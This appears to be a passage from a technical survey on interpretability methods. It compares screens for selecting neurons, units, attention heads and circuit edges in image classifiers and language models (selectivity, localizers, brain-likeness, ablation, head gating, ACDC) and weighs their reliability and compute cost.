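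Tracing explains the score at one position but doesn't automatically explain why competing positions scored lower, and the features don't capture all of the model's activity. Tracing also works on only one prompt at a time. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role in the prompt they are studying, and they expect most heads to do other things in other prompts.

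## Screens based on contrasting stimuli and on likeness to the brain

Researchers select single neurons by their activity, as well as attention heads. Many studies pick neurons that respond more strongly to one kind of input than to others, and infer that the network uses those neurons to process that kind of input. Researchers first tested this inference systematically in image classifiers.

### Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

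Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

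They then zeroed units one at a time and measured how much the network's test loss rose. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, selective units mattered no more than others.

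Depth may explain part of the negative correlation. Units in early layers were less selective, and ablating them did more harm, which is enough to produce a negative correlation across the whole network. Within individual layers, Morcos and colleagues found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones.

Other groups disagreed about what this meant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts that Amjad and colleagues got the same result for single units, but found that selectivity looked beneficial when they ablated many units together. Selective units may therefore compensate for one another. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a class-selective unit hurt accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Such a unit therefore counts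 as a false positive only if the measure is overall accuracy rather than accuracy on the classes that got worse.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because the network learned to work with the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The table gives the results for an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 training runs per setting.

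| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |
| +5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The researchers also checked that the networks had not just moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Selectivity may still help at the start of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it matters for learning in the first epochs.

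These experiments show that a network can classify well with little selectivity, but they don't show which units matter in a network trained in the usual way, which is what a researcher wants to learn from a screen.

### How a localizer works

Neuroscientists define the brain's language regions by their responses rather than by their anatomy. They show a person sentences and lists of non-words in a scanner, and take the regions that respond more to the sentences. This procedure is called a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied it to language models:

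1. Give the model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words.
2. Record every unit's activation at the last token. A unit here is one number in the residual stream at the end of a layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.
3. Compute how reliably each unit responds more strongly to sentences.
4. Keep the top 1 per cent, or 1,310 units in this example.

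The third step uses the statistic from Welch's t-test,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses to the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Like the participation ratio, t ignores the size of the activations.

More stimuli make a real difference between the two sets easier to tell from chance. To score higher than 99 per cent of units would by chance, a unit needs a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations with 240 stimuli per set, and about 1.14 with 10.

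Ablating one of these units also differs from ablating a head, because it removes everything the layers up to that point have added to the unit's value.

### Language units, and weaker results for other abilities

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated language units in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested the models on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. For comparison, they also ablated three random sets of units in each model. The table averages their results over models and benchmarks.

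| Share of units ablated | Drop from language units, in points | Drop from random units, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |

At 1 per cent, removing the language units did more damage than removing random units in all ten models. This is strong evidence that the screen finds units that matter, although the random units came from the whole model and not from the same layers as the language units.

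It is less clear that the units are specific to language. Without them, Mistral 7B continues "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't do any task presented in words, so they could not test whether its other abilities survive. Sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so the contrast may pick out units that the model needs to process any ordinary text.

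They also tried two localizers with narrower contrasts. One is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It compares ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or book gives outdated information. The other is for demanding problems in general. It compares 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15.

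AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised units for hard problems in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. They tested these groups of models for statistical significance, but the tests add little because each group includes only models that showed the effect. Averaged over all ten models, ablating the arithmetic units lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random units. Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on a benchmark of stories about beliefs by 4.9 points, compared with 4.8 for random units. Much of that 4.8-point drop comes from one model, Qwen2.5 3B. Without it, the average drops are 5.1 points for the theory-of-mind units and 3.4 for random units.

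### Units for grammatical agreement

A narrow contrast can work better when there are many examples. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in each pair differ by one grammatical error, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the units, ablated those units, and used the other half to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table shows the average drop in accuracy over seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

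| Ablation | Top units, in points | Random units, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% of units, set to a mean | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Ablating the top 0.5 per cent of units does about 5.5 times as much damage as ablating as many random units, but ablating the top 5 per cent does only 1.2 times as much. Removing 5 per cent of the residual stream at random probably disrupts the whole model, which hides any specific role the selected units have. Units further down the ranking may also contribute less. A researcher who tested only the larger set could easily conclude that the screen had failed.

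For the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced each unit's activation with the mean over every unit in every layer, whereas a standard mean ablation uses each unit's own mean. This shared mean is almost zero in five of the seven models, so for those models the check nearly repeats the original ablation.

The effect also varied widely between models. Ablating the top 1 per cent lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.7 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points instead of 7.6.

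The screen was highly repeatable. For each phenomenon, the two halves of the sentence pairs yielded sets of units that overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. But ablation did not do significantly more damage for the phenomena with the most repeatable units, so finding the same units twice is not evidence that they matter.

The study's main claim is that units are shared between subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these cats"), and agreement between a word such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Units for one kind of agreement overlapped with units for another by 15 to 23 per cent on average, and with units for other phenomena by 6 to 8 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked for units that respond when a word is grammatical but odd in meaning, and these overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. Some of the shared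 units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

They did not ablate the shared units separately, and they say further interventions are needed to establish the units' importance. One such test would be to ablate the units found with subject–verb pairs, then measure accuracy on determiner–noun pairs and on a phenomenon unrelated to agreement.

### When selected units do no more harm than controls

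The clearest negative result comes from *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original localizer study. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same two narrow localizers, again with ten stories per condition for theory of mind. In each model they zeroed the top 1 per cent of units, the bottom 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent, repeating the random choice 15 times. They measured accuracy on three benchmarks of theory of mind and three of mathematical and visual reasoning.

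Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the controls on any of the six. On a text-only mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top or the random ones. Jamaa and colleagues found this surprising because they describe the bottom units as the least active during the task. But if they took these units from the bottom of the contrast ranking, the units may be quite active and respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, which would make the damage less surprising.

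They also swapped the localizers. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units found with arithmetic hurt performance more than ablating the units found with theory-of-mind stories. This result is harder to explain away because both sets came from the top of a ranking and contained the same number of units.

Jamaa and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the stimuli are too narrow. The arithmetic localizer uses only addition and subtraction, so they suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain, and keeping only the units that pass both screens. The second is that the units are too coarse, because the output of a whole layer combines many separate computations.

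Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Repeatability.** Split the ten stories in each condition into halves and run the localizer on each half, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with their sentence pairs. If the halves select different units, the ranking is mostly noise, and the top units should behave like random ones.
- **Broader stimuli.** Add the new stories and problems but keep the same kind of unit. If narrow stimuli are the cause, the top units should start to do more harm than the controls.
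- **Finer units.** Keep the original stimuli, but rank and ablate attention heads or MLP neurons instead.

If a screen used broad stimuli, selected units at a fine grain, and picked the same units when repeated, but disabling those units still did no more harm than disabling random ones, the mistake would be inferring function from selectivity.

The negative result only partly conflicts with "The LLM Language Network", which also found that ablating theory-of-mind units did about as much damage on average as ablating random units. The localizer works mainly for language, where it uses far more stimuli and a much broader contrast.

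### Heads that resemble the human brain

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested how well their language units predicted recordings of people's brain activity as they read. When they selected 0.03 per cent of each model's units, the language units predicted the recordings significantly better than random units did. At 1 per cent, the largest share they ablated, the difference was no longer significant. Their results therefore don't show that likeness to the brain is a good way to choose components.

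Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which attention heads are like the human head?*, tested this directly in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" (AAABAAA), where the answer is "risk". People solved puzzles with the same eight patterns, using pictures instead of words, while EEG (electrodes on the scalp) recorded their brain activity.

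A head's brain score is high if its outputs are similar for patterns that produce similar brain signals. For each of the 28 pairs of patterns, Pinier and colleagues measured how different the average EEG signals were and how different the head's outputs were. The brain score is the rank correlation between the two lists of 28 numbers.

A head's brain score was almost unrelated to its estimated patching effect, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. This is weak evidence on its own, because the scores rest on only 28 distances, which are not independent. Ranking all heads by causal effect is also unreliable when many effects are small. In Llama 3.1 70B, attribution patching and exact patching agreed almost perfectly on the size of the effects (correlation 0.98), but their rank correlation was only 0.60.

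The ablations are more informative. Pinier and colleagues removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss compared with random heads, in points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest patching effect (function-vector heads) | 42.6 | 12.5% |
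| Best at representing the pattern across formats | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention most focused on repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention most focused on the odd symbol out | 0.3 | |

Brain likeness carries some information about a head's importance, since removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. But it is a much worse screen than ranking heads by their causal effect.

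The last two rows come from an analysis of the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama 3.1 70B, which Pinier and colleagues grouped by where they attend in the sequence. Nine of them, the novelty heads, attend to a symbol that occurs only once, such as "risk". Seven others, the repetition heads, attend to symbols that recur. The researchers averaged the attention patterns within each group to make a template, then ranked every head in all 17 models by its similarity to each template.

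Removing novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 novelty heads, almost a sixth of the model's heads, reduced accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent. The result was similar on seven of eight sets of prompts, including retrieval and few-shot learning. On the eighth, ordinary prose, removing novelty heads did about as much harm as removing random ones.

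However, the random heads did not come from the same layers, and a smaller experiment on the same model suggests that this matters. Pinier and colleagues found that removing the 130 heads most similar to the repetition template lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15 points, which reverses the order in the table. The highest-ranking novelty heads may be in layers where removing heads does little damage. Alternatively, these 130 novelty heads may have mattered more because many of them fit the template less closely. Removing 130 random heads from the same layers would show whether novelty heads are less important than other heads in those layers.

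A task-pattern screen for attention to the answer would select many novelty heads, because the symbol that occurs only once is the right answer in five of the eight patterns. People tend to look at the same symbol, and the novelty heads' attention correlated with human gaze in all 17 models. But function-vector heads also attend to that symbol, and removing them ruins performance, so such a screen could not distinguish the two kinds of head.

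## Selecting components by causal effect instead of by pattern

Some researchers first measure causal effects and select components by those, without using attention patterns. This excludes the most obvious false positives, heads that attend to the right word but write nothing the model uses, though other false positives remain.

### A difference between ablation effects

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that retrieve network addresses in five Qwen and Gemma models. Each prompt gives a website's domain name and IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), then asks for one of them, so the model only has to copy the answer.

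They zeroed each head in turn and measured Δ, the fall in the log-probability of the answer's first token. They then patched the 50 heads with the largest falls in two directions. First, they replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that has the same record but asks for the website's category. Then they inserted the head's retrieval output into the category prompt to see whether the address became more likely even though the question didn't ask for it.

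A head that supports all of the model's processing could also do well on these tests. To exclude such heads, Kadir and colleagues also measured Δ on three control tasks: naming the website's category, explaining what "IP" stands for, and doing a sum with no record in the prompt.

selectivity = Δ_target − (Δ_category + Δ_abbreviation + Δ_sum) / 3

They kept heads with a selectivity above zero, and from these took the 20 with the largest combined patching effects.

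Xu's selectivity is a ratio of attention weights, so the two measures can disagree completely. The four heads below are invented.

| Head | Attention ratio | Δ on target | Mean Δ on controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the address and passes it on | 2,295 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Reads the address, but later layers ignore it | 2,295 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepares information for the first head | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
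| Supports all processing | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

An attention threshold of 50 keeps the first two heads, while requiring a positive difference keeps the first and third. Unlike the ratio, the difference doesn't become huge just because a baseline is close to zero. But it doesn't show how much a head affects the controls. A head with effects of 2.0 on the target and 1.8 on the controls has the same difference, 0.2, as one with effects of 0.2 and 0.

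A cut-off at zero is also lenient. Suppose removing a head does 0.2 nats of damage on the target, 0.5 on the category question and none on the other two controls. The control average is 0.17, so the head passes, even though removing it damages the category question more than twice as much as the target. Requiring the target effect to exceed the largest control effect would exclude this head.

### Greedy selection and the vocabulary filter

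Ablating heads one at a time can miss heads that duplicate each other's work, so Kadir and colleagues ran a second search as a check. From the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, they ablated the one that caused the most damage, kept it ablated, and then ablated whichever other head caused the most additional damage. They repeated this until a step added less than 5 per cent of the damage from the first head, or until they had ten heads. This search can detect a backup head once the head it backs up is ablated, but a backup that has no effect when ablated alone would probably never be among the 30.

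The two searches shared only three to five heads, and Kadir and colleagues report that both sets were equally damaging. The overlap (shared heads divided by all distinct heads) was 0.12 to 0.20. These values make the agreement look worse than it is, because the overlap between a list of at most ten heads and a list of 20 can't exceed 0.5.

The last step was meant to discard heads that react to network vocabulary alone. For each of the 20 heads from the first search, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the head's output to recognise retrieval, and dropped the head if the classifier often misclassified the vocabulary question as retrieval. One to nine heads survived per model. They then built classifiers on the full and filtered sets of heads and tested them on a retrieval question with no record. The unfiltered classifiers reported network information every time in all five models.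 Filtering eliminated these errors in the three Qwen models but had no effect on them in the two Gemma models. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts changed by at most 0.3 points, so it did not reveal the problem.

This filter is also a screen, since it depends on what a head's output correlates with, so it could discard a head the task needs. Kadir and colleagues found a mismatch between correlation and effect when they compared neurons (single numbers in a head's output). In four of the five models, the neuron whose removal did the most harm was not the one whose activity best predicted the condition.

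Inserting the surviving heads' outputs into the category prompt raised the address's log-probability by between 0.18 and 9.35 nats, and random sets of the same size had a smaller effect in every model. Replacing the same outputs in the retrieval prompt lowered it by at most 0.103 nats, and in three models the fall rounded to zero. Kadir and colleagues explain that near-certain answers leave little room for a drop. There is plenty of room, but log-probability barely registers changes when the answer is near certain. If the right answer's lead over a single rival shrinks from 9 logits to 6, its log-probability falls by only about 0.002. Logit difference would have shown whether the model needs these heads. Without that measurement, they might be false positives in the three models where the fall rounded to zero.

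The heads may also not be specific to network addresses. They may copy short items from a text in general. In four models, the classifier reacted to a question about a flight gate number. The heads also carried two other kinds of value from the records better than random heads did. A contrast excludes only heads that matter for one of its control tasks, and none of these three controls asked for an unrelated number from the prompt.

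### Fitting all the heads at once

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all heads together. The method freezes the model, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and uses gradients to find the gate values with which the model best predicts the right text. A gate that ends near 1 is ambiguous, because closing it might have made no difference. So the method fits the gates twice more, starting from these values, once with a slight push towards 1 (giving G⁺) and once with a slight push towards 0 (giving G⁻).

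| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with gates of 0.98 and 0.05 has an irrelevance score of 0.93, but a pattern screen could have selected it. The interfering class is for heads like the five in Pythia 1B whose removal improved the model's answers about people and cities. When Nam and colleagues switched heads off in order of their scores, performance fell for facilitating heads, stayed level for irrelevant ones and rose for interfering ones.

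They fitted the gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each do the task. If either of two heads can supply an answer and the fitting procedure favors closed gates, it keeps one head at random and shuts off the other. Each head then looks facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others.

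Heads' roles varied a lot between runs. About 26 per cent of heads counted as facilitating for syntax overall. Over ten runs, the share that counted as facilitating at least once would stay at 26 per cent if roles were fixed, and would reach about 95 per cent if each run picked heads at random. The observed share was 68 to 73 per cent, which is nearer to the random case, so some of the variation could be noise in the fitting. It is unlikely to be all noise, because the scores predicted the effects of switching heads off in the ablation check. Still, one run can't establish that a head is a false positive. A closed gate also sets a head's output to zero, so the method has the same problems as zero ablation.

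Gating identifies heads that matter without showing what they do. A contrastive version narrows down their role by fitting one set of gates to preserve one form of a task and destroy another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate two abilities, learning from examples and following a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals. Gates fitted to preserve the examples format lowered accuracy from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to zero with instructions. The separation was less clean with gates fitted to preserve the instruction format, because accuracy with instructions still fell to 21 per cent.

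### From heads to connections

A head can matter through one of its connections and not the others. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for individual connections, or edges, with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces what one component sends to the other with the value from an altered prompt. It then compares the predictions with the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. If D(H) is the divergence for the current subgraph H, ACDC deletes edge e for good when

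D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

where τ is a threshold the researcher sets. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC is worse at finding components that work against the answer. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the score, it missed the negative name movers, whose removal improves that score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Its results also depend on what it patches in. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched with zeros but did poorly when it patched with activations from altered prompts. The order in which it tests edges can matter too, because if two edges carry the same information, ACDC can delete the first it tests and then need to keep the second.

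ACDC normally keeps or removes each edge at all positions in the text together. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that this pooling causes. First, opposite effects cancel, so an edge with an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another totals zero and is missed. Second, small effects add up, so an edge with an effect of 1 at each of 20 positions ranks above one with an effect of 15 at a single position. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, correcting for either error changed about 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, compared with about 4 per cent from changing only the sample of prompts.

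Haklay and colleagues also say that researchers who traced earlier circuits by hand inferred a connection between two positions when a head attended strongly from one to the other. They question whether strong attention reliably indicates an effect on the answer. This description is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who patched paths before they looked at attention, but the doubt applies to every task-pattern screen.

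Their alternative uses attribution patching to estimate the effect of each edge at each position, including edges that carry information between positions. To handle prompts of different lengths, they group tokens by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject of a sentence about how long something lasted. The resulting circuits had far fewer edges than pooled circuits and matched the model's answers equally well. The effects are still gradient estimates, and the method needs prompts whose parts come in the same order.

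ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, takes the head's attention as the thing to explain. It splits the score for attending from position d to position s into pairs of directions:

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and uₖ, vₖ and σₖ come from a standard decomposition of the head's query and key matrices. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, ACC++ calculates how much each earlier component contributes along each direction. It removes the largest contributions until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals. ACC++ starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats this process for each earlier head it reaches.

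The traces can show why a head attends to a name. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

ACC++ needs neither patching nor an altered prompt. It excludes signals that accompany a head's attention without causing it, but the signals it keeps don't necessarily cause the answer. For example, a trace can include a signal that directs a head to "Kelly" even if the model would have answered correctly without that attention. Removing sets of signals often changed performance on indirect objects, which supports the traces as a whole but not every edge in them. ACC++ also doesn't trace what makes an MLP write a signal.

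### The circuit depends on the inputs

Causal selection would be more convincing if it returned the same circuit each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task using four groups of tokens, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixed group. They repeated each search three times with fresh prompts. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined.

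| Model | Overlap, same token group | Overlap, different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

New prompts of the same kind changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different kind of token did. But each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and removing it left accuracy at or near zero. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

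Most of the edges found for only one token group turned up in just one of three searches. Many involve attention sinks or heads with diffuse attention. Adding them to the shared edges helped on other token groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. These edges have a causal effect on copying, but they are false positives for a mechanism specific to rare or common words.

Test results also depend on whether a circuit is specified by individual connections (edges) or by whole heads. If a circuit includes one edge from a head, a researcher can test it with only that edge intact or with all of the head's outgoing edges intact. For the edges common to all five groups in Pythia 1.4B, keeping all the outgoing edges raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Testing a list of heads always keeps all their outgoing edges, so the list can look sufficient because of edges that nobody selected.

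*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores in GPT-2 small vary from one input to the next even when causal effects are computed exactly rather than approximated. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a more stable variant of edge attribution patching, but still finds distinct circuits for different sentence templates.

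Researchers disagree about whether different circuits function the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that theirs were largely interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but that their functional agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). That study varied analytic choices such as the metric and the type of ablation, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the tokens. Changing the metric or the ablation may change what counts as the task, which could explain the disagreement. Repeating the search and keeping what most runs select is a sensible precaution, and it raised accuracy by about 5 points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits.

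### What it costs, and when to screen first

Consider a model with about 1,000 heads, arranged as 32 layers of 32. The table gives the approximate cost per prompt.

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Task-pattern screen | 1 forward |
| ACC++ | 1 forward, plus calculations on the recorded activations |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Ablating every head alone | 1,000 forward |
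| Kadir and colleagues' procedure | 1,500 forward |
| Causal Head Gating | 1 forward and 1 backward per fitting step |
| ACDC | 540,000 forward |

The figure of 1,500 holds if the researcher runs the control tasks only for the 50 heads that reach the patching stage. It includes 255 passes for the greedy search. The ACDC figure counts edges as Bayat Makou and colleagues do for Pythia, with one pass per edge. *Query Circuits* (2025) counts two passes per edge, and reports that ACDC took about five hours on one A100 graphics processor for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while attribution methods took less than ten seconds.

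These faster approximations are more reliable for ranking heads than for assembling a circuit from edges. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects under exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. But in four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79 to 99 per cent. *Failure by Interference* (2025) also reports that edge attribution patching gave unfaithful circuits on a parenthesis-balancing task, so the researchers returned to exact patching and searched only attention heads.

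For one task and 1,000 heads, saving compute is therefore a weak reason to start with a pattern screen. With 200 prompts, ablating every head takes about 200,000 forward passes, which is feasible for a small model, and attribution patching gives a reasonable shortlist in a few hundred passes. The screen makes more sense for following heads through hundreds of training checkpoints or trying many patterns on the same recordings. It also works before a model can do the task, when an ablation has no performance to reduce.

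A screen is a sensible first step for induction too, since researchers know the pattern well and ablation has repeatedly confirmed that many of the heads the screen finds matter for copying. For a composed task in an unfamiliar model, researchers would have to guess the patterns, so it is better to shortlist heads by estimated effect, confirm them by exact ablation, and then use their attention patterns to work out what they do.
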